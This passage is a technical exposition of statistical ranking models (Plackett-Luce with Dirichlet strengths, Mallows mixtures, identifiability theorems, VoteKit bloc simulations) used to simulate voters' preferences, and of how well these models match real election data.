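The Dirichlet distribution produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1, which suits strengths because only their ratios matter. Its symmetric form treats all candidates alike and has one parameter, the concentration α. The probability density of a set of strengths is proportional to the product of v^(α − 1) over all strengths v. At α = 1 the exponent is 0, so every set of strengths is equally likely. Above 1 the density falls to zero as any strength approaches 0, which favours nearly equal strengths. Below 1 the density rises as a strength approaches 0, which favours very unequal strengths.

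VoteKit describes a large α as equal support for all candidates and a small α as strong support for one, and reports that its developers' research group has used 2 as the large value and 1/2 as the small one. The exact meaning of these numbers for disagreement takes a few steps to derive:

1. Dirichlet strengths are independent draws from a gamma distribution with shape α, all divided by their sum.
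2. The sum cancels in the pair probability p = v/(v + w), so p depends on two independent gamma draws. Such a ratio follows the beta distribution with both parameters equal to α.
3. That distribution has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4(2α + 1)).
4. The average of 2p(1 − p) is twice the mean minus twice the average of p². The average of p² is 1/4 plus the variance, so the result is 1/2 − 1/(2(2α + 1)), which simplifies to **α/(2α + 1)**.

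The chance that two voters disagree about a pair of candidates therefore averages α/(2α + 1) over draws of the strengths, whatever the number of candidates. This chance varies a great deal from draw to draw.

| α | Chance that two voters disagree on a pair | Average agreement index | Chance that a pair splits more unevenly than 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 20% |
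| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 6% |

(The agreement index is for a large electorate.) The customary small and large values thus produce electorates with about the same average agreement as Mallows models with norm-φ of 0.36 and 0.63. Both lie well between unanimity and impartial culture, so an experiment that uses only these two settings tests neither near-consensus nor near-randomness.

As α approaches 0, the chance of disagreement falls towards 0 on every pair of candidates. The strongest candidate takes nearly all the first places, the second strongest dominates the third in the same way, and so on down the list, so describing a small α as support for one strong candidate can also mislead. To simulate one strong candidate and several equally weak ones, a researcher has to set the strengths by hand, as in the example with 20, 1, 1 and 1.

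The next table compares this recipe at α = 1 with a fixed ratio of 2. "First place" is the average share of voters who rank the strongest candidate first.

| Candidates | Disagreement per pair, ratio 2 | First place, ratio 2 | Disagreement per pair, α = 1 | First place, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 52% | 0.33 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.33 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 50% | 0.33 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.33 | 9% |
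| 100 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.33 | 5% |

The fixed-ratio and Dirichlet recipes are hard to tell apart with five candidates but give very different votes with a hundred. As the number of candidates grows, a fixed ratio preserves the favourite's share of first places, as a fixed φ does in the Mallows model, while a fixed α preserves the average agreement, as a fixed norm-φ does. The Dirichlet recipe has one advantage over norm-φ. If we delete candidates at random from Plackett-Luce votes with Dirichlet strengths, the shortened votes follow exactly the same model with the same α, whereas shortened Mallows votes only approximately follow a Mallows model with the same norm-φ.

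*Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives* (Laird, Malmskog and colleagues, 2026) generates ballots for 10,000 maps of multi-member districts. It prints the correct density but describes the effect of α backwards, saying that a large α favours one candidate and a small α gives even support. A reader who followed this description would pick α = 2 for a race with a clear favourite and get an average agreement index of 0.38 instead of 0.64.

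*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) correctly uses larger α for more similar candidates. It tests five voting rules on simulated profiles of 1,000 ballots, with α of 2 and 3 for similar candidates and 1/2 and 1/3 for a dominant one. But its ballots come from a Bradley-Terry model, in which a ranking's probability is proportional to the product of v/(v + w) over all pairs in it, where v belongs to the higher candidate. This is the same as comparing every pair separately and starting again if the results form a cycle, as in Condorcet's process. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, abc has a probability of 0.432 and 70% of voters rank a above b, compared with 0.381 and 67% under Plackett-Luce. So α/(2α + 1) is exact for the single comparisons in this model, but the finished ballots agree more than it implies.

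### Pair shares determine the whole model

If a share p of voters prefers a candidate of strength v to one of strength w, then p = v/(v + w), so v/w = p/(1 − p). Ouaguenouni and colleagues use this to prove that, under the Plackett-Luce model, pairwise comparisons are enough to determine the probability of every ranking. They choose one candidate as a reference and calculate every other candidate's strength from the share of voters who prefer that candidate to the reference. If 2/3 of voters prefer a to b and 1/3 prefer c to b, then a has twice b's strength and c has half of it, which gives 4, 2 and 1 again. These strengths imply that 80% of voters prefer a to c, even though no voter was asked to compare the two.

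With ten candidates, nine of the 45 pairwise shares are enough to recover the Plackett-Luce model. Ouaguenouni and his co-authors conclude that anyone with good reason to believe the model holds can ask people for pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings.

Pair data alone cannot fully justify using Plackett-Luce strengths, but they do allow one check. The odds must multiply along a chain, so if the odds are 2 to 1 for a over b and 2 to 1 for b over c, they must be 4 to 1 for a over c. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call this Luce's product rule and describe it as the classical test when only choices between two options are available. A large Mallows electorate with φ = 0.5 fails the test, since its odds are 2 to 1 for each of the first two pairs but only 3.2 to 1 for a over c.

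An electorate split evenly between two opposite rankings passes the test. If half the voters rank abc and half cba, the odds are even on every pair, and 1 × 1 = 1. The only Plackett-Luce model with even odds on every pair has equal strengths, so it gives each of the six rankings a probability of 1/6, including the four that no voter holds.

One set of strengths cannot produce camps by any other route either, for the same reason as a single Mallows model. Wherever a candidate stands directly above a stronger one, swapping the two makes the vote more likely, because the stronger candidate leaves the pool earlier and the weaker one then faces less competition. The distribution therefore has one peak, the strongest-first ranking. (If some strengths are equal, the rankings that differ only in the order of those candidates share the peak.)

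The same holds for the positions of single candidates. Ouaguenouni and colleagues simulated seven kinds of electorate with 256 candidates and examined how each candidate's positions were distributed. Under Plackett-Luce, with strengths that rise in equal steps, the distributions were of the one-peak type, whereas under mixtures of Mallows models they shifted towards two peaks. They explain this informally by saying that a few strong candidates crowd the top and push the others down.

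For long lists of candidates, the alarm clocks can be used to prove that the probability density of a candidate's position never has more than one peak. Let the candidate have strength v, and let w stand for the strength of each rival. When there are many rivals, the share whose alarms have rung by time t is almost certain, so the time at which the candidate's own alarm rings almost exactly determines its relative position. If it rings at time t, the density at the corresponding position is v divided by the average, over all rivals, of w × e^((v − w)t). Each of these terms is an exponential curve in t, and an average of exponential curves can fall and then rise but can never rise and then fall. Dividing v by this average reverses the pattern, so the density can only rise and then fall, or move in one direction throughout.

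No choice of strengths therefore produces a candidate whom many voters rank near the top, many near the bottom and few in between. Simulating such a candidate requires giving separate groups of voters their own strengths.

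## Mixtures: several groups of voters

A mixture model can simulate opposing camps by dividing the electorate into groups, or components. Each group has its own ranking model and a weight, the probability that a voter belongs to it. To draw a vote, a computer picks a group according to the weights and then draws a ranking from that group's model. If a ranking has probability 0.4 in a group with weight 0.7 and 0.1 in a group with weight 0.3, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31.

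Voters are still independent, because the model draws each voter's group separately. Group sizes therefore vary from profile to profile. With two equal weights and 100 voters, the size of each group has a standard deviation of 5, and the groups are exactly equal in 8% of profiles. A researcher who needs exact halves, as in the antagonism profile, has to set the group sizes directly.

### Disagreement within and between groups

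Take one pair of candidates, a and b, and let pᵣ be the share of group r that ranks a above b. The share p in the whole electorate is the weighted average of the pᵣ. Two voters picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which splits into two parts as follows:

1. Two voters from group r disagree with probability 2pᵣ − 2pᵣ². The weighted average of this over the groups is 2p minus twice the average of pᵣ².
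2. Two voters from the whole electorate disagree with probability 2p − 2p².
3. The second quantity exceeds the first by twice the gap between the average of pᵣ² and p². That gap is the variance of pᵣ between groups.

So **2p(1 − p) = the weighted average of 2pᵣ(1 − pᵣ) + 2 × the variance of pᵣ**.

Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another, equally large, rank a above b. Overall p is 0.6, so two randomly chosen voters disagree about this pair with probability 0.48. Two voters from the same group disagree with probability 0.18 in the first group and 0.42 in the second, an average of 0.30. The remaining 0.18 comes from the difference between the groups and is twice the variance of p across them, which is 0.09. For two groups with weights w and 1 − w, this variance is w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)². Summing over all pairs of candidates splits the expected swap distance between two voters into the same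 within-group and between-group parts.

Anyone who knows the pair shares knows the total, but the split requires knowing the groups as well.

### Two groups with opposite central rankings

Suppose half the voters follow a Mallows model with central ranking abc, and the other half follow one with central ranking cba and the same φ. If a share q of the first group ranks a above b, a share 1 − q of the second group does, so the average over all voters is 1/2. The same holds for every pair, any φ and any number of candidates, as long as one central ranking is the reverse of the other. Pair data therefore give no information about φ, and the agreement index of a large electorate is 0 for every φ.

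The votes themselves change a great deal:

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected swap distance between two voters | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Part within groups | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| Part between groups | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Candidate a first, second, third | 0.357, 0.286, 0.357 | 0.455, 0.090, 0.455 |
| Candidate b first, second, third | 0.286, 0.429, 0.286 | 0.090, 0.820, 0.090 |
| Voters who rank abc or cba | 43% | 82% |

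The entries for a are averages over two Mallows groups. At φ = 0.5, a is first, second and third with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in the first group and 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 in the second, and a sixth of the disagreement is between the groups. At φ = 0.1, three quarters of it is between the groups, and few voters rank b first or last because both central rankings put b in the middle.

*Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Awasthi, Sheffet and colleagues, 2014) uses the same construction to prove that no method can learn a Mallows mixture from pairwise comparisons alone, however large the sample. Complete rankings do determine φ in this example, because abc and cba are each 1/φ + φ − 1 times as common as each of the other four rankings. This ratio is 1.5 at φ = 0.5 and 9.1 at φ = 0.1.

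A mixture can also produce profiles that a single group cannot. As φ rises, a single group's profile moves along what Szufa (2024), in *Map of Elections*, calls a path from identity to uniformity. With two equal groups whose centres are opposite, the profile instead moves from antagonism to uniformity.

### Unequal weights

Now give the group around abc a weight w above 1/2. The pair share becomes wq + (1 − w)(1 − q), and the gap between the two sides becomes (2w − 1)(2q − 1). Averaging over all pairs gives

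agreement index = (2w − 1) × (1 − norm-φ).

The weights and the dispersion therefore multiply, so different combinations of the two can give nearly the same index. If 70% of voters rank abc and 30% rank cba, the index is 0.40. A single Mallows group with φ = 0.5 and no opposing group has an index of 0.397, even though the first electorate contains only two different ballots and the second contains all six.

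The disagreement that comes from differences between two groups shrinks as the smaller group's share of voters falls. If each group is unanimous and their rankings are opposite, this disagreement is 2w(1 − w) on every pair, where w is one group's share. That is 0.50 when the groups are equal, 0.42 when they split 70% to 30%, and 0.18 when they split 90% to 10%.

### Random central rankings

Simulations often model no particular camps and draw each group's central ranking at random. Two random rankings order half of all pairs differently on average. With ten candidates, the distance between two random centres averages 22.5 swaps out of 45, with a standard deviation of 5.6, and the chance that one is the reverse of the other is one in 3.6 million. If the voters within each group all agree, the agreement index averages 1/2, compared with 0 for opposite centres.

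Whether such groups are clearly separated depends on φ and the number of candidates. The table shows how often two voters disagree on a pair of candidates when there are two equal-sized groups with φ = 0.5 and random centres.

| Candidates | Two voters from the same group | Two voters from the whole electorate | Share of disagreement between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 43% | 16% |
| 10 | 25% | 37% | 34% |
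| 20 | 14% | 32% | 56% |
| 100 | 3% | 27% | 88% |

Two voters from different groups disagree on half the pairs, however many candidates there are. At a fixed φ, voters in the same group disagree on a smaller share of pairs as the number of candidates grows. Adding candidates therefore separates groups whose votes used to overlap, although no parameter has changed. At a fixed norm-φ of 0.5, by contrast, the share of disagreement that lies between groups only rises from 16% with five candidates to about 20% with a hundred.

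Three or more groups can also produce Condorcet cycles, which a large single-group Mallows electorate cannot. Take three equal groups with centres abc, bca and cab. At φ = 0.5, the shares of each group that rank a above b are 2/3, 5/21 and 2/3, which average 52.4%. By symmetry, 52.4% of all voters rank b above c, and 52.4% rank c above a. At φ = 0.1, each of the three majorities is 61%.

### Same central ranking, different dispersion

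Groups can also share a central ranking and differ only in how closely they follow it. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture to simulate students' rankings of schools for cases where education authorities publish only summary statistics. The model gives each of New York's 32 residential districts its own central ranking of school programmes and splits the district's students into equal-sized groups with different values of φ. These values are the same in every district.

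For example, if half the voters in a three-candidate election have φ = 0.1 and half have φ = 1, all centred on the ranking abc, the average distance from abc is 0.85 swaps. A single group with φ = 0.464 has the same average. But the mixture has more voters at both extremes, with 49% holding abc and 8.4% holding its reverse, compared with 41% and 4.1% in the single group. The voters who hold the reverse ranking are not a separate bloc. The mixture still has only one peak, because a ranking's probability falls with its distance from abc in every group where φ is below 1.

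To fit the model, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulate students' lists, run the algorithm that assigns students to schools, and compare the outcome with published figures such as the share of students who got one of their top three choices. They adjust each φ in turn, then move programmes down the central rankings if the simulated students overfill them and up if they underfill them. In New York the simulated top-three share differs from the real one by 5.55 percentage points on average. The error rises to 45 points if all districts share one central ranking, and to 68 if every student submits the district's central ranking unchanged, so variation between districts and variation within them both matter.

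The model is less able to represent places where voters disagree more than elsewhere. In Chile, where it treats 56 provinces as districts, the largest error was in the region of La Araucanía. Most applicants there come from the province of Cautín, where only 13.4% of students' top-three choices match the top three of the central ranking, compared with 32.9% nationally. Since all provinces share the same values of φ, the model cannot make the rankings of Cautín's students more varied than those in other provinces.

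Some conclusions about a mixture depend on the group whose members disagree most, which is the one with the largest φ. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) considers a website that chooses k comments to display, aiming for a high total score for, say, civility. The choice must also represent the users: if at least 1/k of them all approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of a displayed comment. Users' rankings come from a Mallows mixture in which each group has its own weight, centre and φ, and users approve of their top few comments. The paper bounds how many times higher the total score could be without the representation requirement. This bound depends on the number of groups and the largest φ, but not on the groups' weights or centres.

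With eight of 100 comments displayed, three groups, and five approvals per user, the factor is at most 1.6 with 95% probability if the largest φ is 0.3. The bound rises to 4 at φ = 0.5 and sets no limit at φ = 0.7. It weakens because users become more likely to leave their group's favourite comment out of their top five, with probabilities of 0.2%, 3% and 17% at these three values of φ. A looser group therefore needs more displayed comments to be sure of representation.

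### Two-peaked positions among 256 candidates

Ouaguenouni and colleagues simulated rankings of 256 candidates, using mixtures of two and four groups with φ = 0.3. Candidates' positions shifted towards two-peaked distributions under Mallows mixtures but not under Plackett-Luce. For each candidate, they calculated the skewness of its positions, which measures how lopsided they are, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how far they spread into the tails. A candidate that half the voters put in one position and half in another has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. If every position is equally likely, the value is about −1.2. A curve on the plot of the two measures separates one-peaked distributions from two-peaked ones.

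Candidates also stayed on the one-peaked side under single-peaked preferences and under models that place voters and candidates in space. Ouaguenouni and colleagues attribute the mixtures' shift to candidates whom the groups rank differently.

The choice of φ made the shift very likely. With 256 candidates, φ = 0.3 corresponds to a norm-φ of 0.007, so voters in each group put most candidates within a place or two of their position in the group's central ranking. If the central rankings are random, a candidate's positions in two of them are 85 places apart on average. The experiment is good evidence that mixtures can produce two-peaked candidates, but it included no groups with a higher φ, so it doesn't show at what φ the peaks merge.

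Skewness depends on voters' favourites within sets of up to four candidates, and excess kurtosis on sets of up to five, so data on pairs and triples are not enough to detect the peaks in this way.

### Voter blocs and candidate slates

Mixtures of Plackett-Luce models give each group its own strengths. With many candidates that means many numbers to choose, so the VoteKit package organises them by party or a similar division. Laird and colleagues, who use the package to simulate elections to Colorado's House of Representatives, describe its ingredients:

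- A bloc is a group of voters with similar voting patterns.
- A slate is the set of candidates that a bloc prefers.
- A cohesion parameter is the share of a bloc's support that goes to a given slate. Each bloc has one for every slate, and they add up to 1.
- A preference interval is a bloc's set of strengths for the candidates on one slate. These can be fixed numbers or draws from a Dirichlet distribution.

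The package has two ways of filling a ballot. The name version multiplies each candidate's strength by the cohesion parameter of their slate, then draws candidates one at a time, as in any Plackett-Luce model. The slate version first uses the cohesion parameters to assign a slate to each place on the ballot, dropping a slate once it has as many places as candidates. It then fills in the names by drawing candidates within each slate according to their strengths.

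The two versions give the same probabilities for first place but not for lower places. Suppose a bloc gives 90% of its support to slate A, which has two equally strong candidates, and 10% to slate B, which also has two. In both versions, an A candidate takes first place 90% of the time. When that happens, the remaining strengths in the name version are 0.45 for the other A candidate and 0.05 for each B candidate, so the other A candidate takes second place with probability 0.45/0.55 = 82%. In the slate version, that probability is still 90%.

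The slate version therefore lacks the independence property of the Plackett-Luce model. An A candidate's odds against a particular B candidate are 9 to 1 for first place, but rise to 18 to 1 once the other A candidate is ranked. This partly solves Debreu's bus problem. If the car forms one slate and the two buses another, with a cohesion of 1/2 each, half the voters rank the car first, as they should, but a quarter still rank it between the buses.

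In the Colorado study, the blocs are the Democratic and Republican voters in the 2022 race for attorney general. Each simulated district elects five members from nine candidates, and each party runs two more candidates than its expected number of seats. Laird and colleagues used exit polls to set cohesion at 93% for Democrats and 88% for Republicans. They drew all strengths from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. They chose the slate version because they judged that real voters put party before candidate.

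In a district with five Democratic and four Republican candidates, a Democratic voter ranks all five Democrats above every Republican with probability 0.93⁵ = 70% in the slate version, compared with 46% in the name version with equal strengths.

The cohesion figures also rest on the strong assumption that voters choose between the parties independently at each place on the ballot. In an exit poll, 93% of Democrats chose their party's candidate when they had one vote. When the model applies that figure to every place, 30% of Democrats in the example mix the parties before their own candidates run out. If the same 7% of voters cross over every time, the real figure would be much closer to 7%. The effect on the outcome is smaller than these percentages suggest, because Laird and colleagues then shorten the ballots to lengths adapted from a council election in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and only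 11% of the ballots still list all nine candidates.

Splitting disagreement into within-bloc and between-bloc parts shows what cohesion contributes. In an example with two equally large blocs and one candidate from each party, 93% of one bloc and 12% of the other prefer the Democrat. Two random voters then disagree with probability 0.50, of which 0.33 comes from differences between the blocs. For two candidates of the same party, each bloc's strengths are drawn separately. Two voters disagree about these candidates with probability 0.42 on average, of which only 0.08 comes from differences between the blocs.

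On average, the simulated elections gave the Democrats 38.2 of the 65 seats, compared with the 35.7 they would have won if each district's seats had been divided in proportion to the parties' shares of its voters. Laird and colleagues attribute the difference to the Republicans' lower cohesion.

### Finding the blocks from the votes

In VoteKit the user decides which candidates belong together. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (Santi, Friel and Vitelli, 2026) instead describes a model that estimates groups of both voters and candidates from the rankings. Voters fall into clusters and candidates into blocks, and within a cluster all candidates in a block have the same strength. Clusters can value a block differently, but the blocks are the same for every cluster. The model also estimates how many clusters and blocks there are.

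Grouping candidates into blocks that share a strength greatly reduces the number of parameters. For two clusters and ten candidates, an ordinary Plackett-Luce mixture needs 20 strengths, while a model with three blocks needs 6. The reduction is larger in the paper's main application, where 2,617 tumour samples act as voters and rank their 500 most active genes out of 1,247. There the block model predicted samples better than a mixture with a separate strength for each gene.

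Candidates in the same block share a strength, which limits the disagreement the model can represent. Every cluster splits evenly over two such candidates, so two voters disagree about them with probability 1/2, and none of that disagreement comes from differences between clusters. If one cluster prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the two candidates must be in different blocks.

*Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) divides the candidates of a real election into slates without using a probability model. It places each ballot between the slates, nearer to the one it supports more strongly. A plot of the ballots' positions shows how polarized the electorate is between those slates.

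### Can votes reveal the Plackett-Luce groups?

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution of votes, ignoring settings that differ only in the names of the groups. If a mixture isn't identifiable, we may be unable to determine the groups even from an unlimited number of votes.

This problem arises even with two groups and three candidates. In each of the four groups below, b and c are equally strong, and the strengths add up to 1.

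| | Weight | Strength of a | Strength of b and of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1, first group | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mixture 1, second group | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mixture 2, first group | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mixture 2, second group | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both mixtures give abc and acb a probability of 0.26 each, bac and cab 0.147 each, and bca and cba 0.093 each, so no sample of votes can distinguish them. In the first mixture, a fifth of the voters belong to a group that considers a the weakest candidate. In the second, a is the strongest candidate in both groups, and the groups differ only in how much they favour it. Two voters disagree about a and b with probability 0.444 in both mixtures, but differences between the groups contribute 0.056 to that probability in the first and 0.042 in the second.

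The example follows a general construction by Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, who prove three results for k groups and m candidates:

- If k ≥ (m + 1)/2, the mixture is not identifiable.
- If k = 2 and m ≥ 4, it is identifiable.
- If m ≥ 6 and k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, it is generically identifiable, which means that the ambiguous parameter settings have zero volume among all the possible settings. The brackets round down to a whole number.

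With ten candidates, some mixtures of six or more groups are ambiguous, but almost all mixtures of up to 4! = 24 groups are not. With five candidates, some mixtures of three or more groups are ambiguous, and the result about almost all mixtures does not apply. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is the case for four voting blocs fitted to an Irish election with five candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well, though they do not show that such a set exists.

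Partial rankings reveal less about a mixture than full rankings do. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) considers voters who report their top choices, up to the first l₁ places, and also rank sets of up to l₂ candidates. A mixture of k groups is not identifiable from these data if k ≥ (l₁ + l₂ + 1)/2. With pairs alone (l₁ = 0, l₂ = 2), even two groups are not identifiable, however many candidates there are. Adding rankings of three candidates does not help, because the limit rises only to k ≥ 2. By contrast, pairs are enough to determine the parameters of a single Plackett-Luce group.

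### Can votes reveal the Mallows groups?

Awasthi and colleagues proved that a mixture of two Mallows models is identifiable, provided that the two differ in their central ranking or their φ. Both weights must be positive and both values of φ strictly between 0 and 1. The centres may be as close together as one likes. Their algorithm finds both centres exactly, and the weights and dispersions to any chosen accuracy ε below

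ε₀ = w²(1 − φ)¹⁰ / (16 m²² φ²),

where w is the smaller weight and φ the larger dispersion. It succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/m³, from a number of votes polynomial in m, 1/ε, the inverse weights and 1/(φ(1 − φ)) for each group.

The algorithm uses the candidates each voter ranks in the top three places. In a single Mallows group, the chance that three given candidates fill those places is proportional to the product of their chances of coming first. In a mixture of two groups, that chance is a sum of two such products, one for each group. With enough triples the algorithm can separate the two products, which it could not do from pairs alone. Each group's first-place chances then give the top of its central ranking and its φ.

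The guarantee shows that the groups can in principle be detected from the votes, but it doesn't help in choosing a sample size. With ten candidates, equal weights and φ = 0.5 in both groups, ε₀ is about 6 × 10⁻²⁷.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested the algorithm on five million simulated rankings of ten candidates, with 20 runs for each distance between the centres. They compared it with expectation-maximisation, the most popular method, which guesses the groups, divides each vote among them in proportion to how well they fit it, refits the groups and repeats. With centres 4 swaps apart, their algorithm found both centres in 40% of the runs and expectation-maximisation in none. At 24 swaps the figures were 100% and 30%, and for exactly opposite centres 100% and 60%. The groups were mostly tight, with half the values of φ below 0.08, so expectation-maximisation often failed even when the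 two camps were compact and opposed.

For more than two groups, the main result is by Liu and Moitra (2018), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*. Its conditions use the total variation distance between two models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of rankings:

- The number of groups k is a constant.
- Every two groups are at least μ apart in total variation distance.
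- Every group is at least μ away from impartial culture.
- There are at least 10k² candidates.

Under these conditions, an algorithm finds every centre exactly, and the weights and dispersions to within θ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time and the number of votes it needs are polynomial in m, 1/μ, 1/θ, log(1/δ) and the inverse of the smallest weight. Two groups require 40 candidates and four require 160, far more than most ballots contain.

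A second theorem covers groups that differ in dispersion, even if they share a centre, as in the school-choice model. It requires that the values of φ differ from each other by at least some γ, that no φ exceeds 1 − γ, and that there are at least 10k candidates. The power of m in the running time then no longer grows with the number of groups. But the theorem assumes complete rankings, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had only summary statistics for New York, so it does not show that their fitted groups are the real ones.

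Some conditions of this kind are unavoidable. If equal-sized groups with the same φ are centred on each of the m! possible rankings, the mixture is impartial culture whatever the value of φ, so φ cannot be inferred from the votes. But if all groups have the same known φ below 1, different mixtures always produce different distributions. Liu and Moitra also prove that learning k groups to within μ takes at least (1/μ)²ᵏ⁻¹ votes in the worst case. For μ = 0.1, this means at least 1,000 votes for two groups, 100,000 for three and ten million for four.

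## How closely the models match real votes

Researchers can test a model against real votes by comparing summaries of simulated and real votes, such as the share of voters who put each candidate in each position, or by calculating how probable the model makes the real ballots. The two methods don't always favour the same model, and the results of the first depend heavily on how researchers treat ballots that leave candidates out.

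### Eleven data sets, ten candidates each

In the 2021 paper that introduced the normalised dispersion, Boehmer and colleagues placed eleven real data sets among simulated elections. Four were political (Glasgow council elections, Aspen council elections, the Irish general election in Dublin North and Meath, and votes held by trade unions and other organisations). Four came from sport (the Tour de France, the Giro d'Italia, speed skating and figure skating), with each stage, lap or judge counted as a voter. The other three were surveys about sushi, T-shirt designs and cities.

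Positionwise distance, as the 2021 paper defines it, needs complete rankings of equal length, which few of these sources supply. The researchers therefore prepared the data in five steps:

1. In the two cycling sets and the speed skating set, they deleted candidates and voters until every ranking contained at least 70% of the candidates and every candidate appeared in at least 70% of the rankings.
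2. They dropped every profile with fewer than ten candidates.
3. They completed short ballots one place at a time. If a ballot stopped after t candidates, they picked at random another ballot from the same profile that began with the same t candidates and went further, and copied its next candidate. If there was no such ballot, they added a random candidate.
4. They kept the ten candidates with the highest Borda scores. (A candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot.)
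5. They drew fifteen elections from each data set by picking a profile at random and then 100 of its votes, with repeats if it had fewer than 100.

This gave 165 elections. To find the best dispersion, they tried 501 evenly spaced values between unanimity and impartial culture, drew 100 Mallows elections at each, and kept the value with the smallest average distance to the real elections. The table converts their results to norm-φ. Distances are given as fractions of the distance from identity to uniformity.

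| Real elections | Number | Best norm-φ | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| Sport | 60 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.080 |
| Surveys | 45 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.034 |
| All | 165 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.106 |

Even two samples of 100 votes from the same model differ, so part of each distance is due to chance. Under impartial culture with ten candidates, the share of voters who put a given candidate in the top i places varies between samples with a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. Summing the typical differences between two samples over all candidates and positions gives a distance of about 0.13. This distance is slightly smaller under a Mallows model, and choosing the best matching of candidates reduces it further. Chance can therefore account for most of the 0.15 distance for political elections, and by this measure a single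 Mallows setting describes them well.

It cannot explain the 0.27 in sport. Most sports elections are close to identity, but the Giro elections are not, so no single dispersion value fits them all closely. The survey figure is based on only four profiles, since all fifteen sushi elections are samples from the same 5,000 ballots. The figure skating profiles have about nine judges each, so a sample of 100 votes repeats each judge's ranking about eleven times.

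Boehmer and colleagues recommend values equivalent to a norm-φ of 0.70 to 0.78 for simulating elections especially close to real ones, and 0.5 to 0.8 for covering the whole range of real elections. They found that urn elections were, on average, far from the real ones.

### What completing and cutting do to a profile

Step 3 assumes that voters who stop early would have continued like those who ranked more candidates. This can create structure that no voter reported. If forty ballots begin with a and b, and only one of them names a third candidate, step 3 puts that candidate third on the other thirty-nine.

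In small profiles the same step mostly adds noise. Elections held by unions and other organisations average 12 candidates and 988 voters. Twelve candidates can fill the first three places in 1,320 ways, so for many ballots that stop after three names, no longer ballot starts with the same three. These ballots get a random fourth candidate, which makes a later match even less likely, so the rest of the ballot is close to impartial culture.

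Cutting to the ten best candidates also lowers agreement, because it removes the weak candidates whom nearly everyone ranks below the strong ones. Suppose votes over 50 candidates follow a Mallows model with a norm-φ of 0.3, which means φ = 0.815. Keeping only the top ten in the central ranking leaves φ unchanged, but with ten candidates that φ corresponds to a norm-φ of 0.73. The agreement index therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.27. The cut has little effect in Glasgow, with about 11 candidates, but a large effect for the Tour de France, with about 55, or the Giro, with about 152.

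Boehmer and colleagues checked other sizes and found that Mallows elections with a fixed norm-φ have about the same position on the map for 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidates. That test used only simulated elections, so it doesn't show that real elections keep their positions when researchers include more of their candidates.

### Raw ballots of every size

Faliszewski and colleagues avoided both steps in their paper on elections of different sizes. They took unprocessed elections from PrefLib, with 3 to about 2,600 candidates and 4 to about 64,000 voters, and used at most ten files from any one data set. They computed agreement, diversity and polarization indices for each election, and compared two elections by the straight-line distance between their sets of indices. With many candidates, identity and uniformity are about 1.4 apart on this scale.

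Most PrefLib elections fell among three kinds of simulated election:

- Mallows elections with a norm-φ between 0.2 and 0.7.
- Urn elections with a copying parameter between 0.2 and 0.5. At these values, the second voter repeats the first voter's ranking with a probability of about 1/6 and 1/3.
- Euclidean elections, in which voters and candidates are random points in a space of 2 to 10 dimensions and voters prefer the nearer candidates.

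The limits for Mallows are approximate. The researchers set them by finding which Mallows elections had the same horizontal position on the map as most of the real ones, leaving out real elections very close to identity. Ten Spotify charts, for example, were nearest to Mallows elections with a norm-φ of 0.10.

This method treats unranked candidates as tied, and ties can count as agreement. For each pair of candidates, agreement is the larger of the gap between the two sides and the share of voters who leave both unranked. This matters a lot for the cities survey, in which 392 people ranked some of 36 cities in one profile and some of 48 in the other. The two profiles have agreement indices of 0.69 and 0.76, and the nearest simulated elections are Mallows elections with a norm-φ of 0.36 and 0.31. In the 2021 study, the same survey was practically impartial culture.

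If every respondent ranked exactly six cities, 42 × 41 of the 48 × 47 ordered pairs in a 48-city survey would be tied on each ballot, or 76%. With 36 cities, 30 × 29 of the 36 × 35 pairs would be tied, or 69%. These percentages exactly match the published indices, so the agreement probably comes from ties alone, and the respondents may agree on nothing else. The 2021 result would be just as artificial, because no ballot would have had a seventh city to copy, and everything below sixth place would have been random.

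The same problem affects any survey that asks for a short list. Feng and Tang describe the second part of the sushi survey, in which 5,000 people ranked their top ten out of 100 kinds. Each of these ballots leaves 81% of all pairs tied, so the agreement index would be at least 0.81 even if people had chosen their ten at random.

Short ballots may also explain why the two studies disagree about the urn model, which Faliszewski and colleagues defend as realistic. All ten New South Wales elections in their sample were nearest to urn elections, and voters there often rank only a few candidates. If a hundred people mark only candidate a, their ballots are identical, much like the copies an urn model produces. The 2021 method of completing ballots would turn them into many different rankings.

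### Little polarization, and a gap on the map

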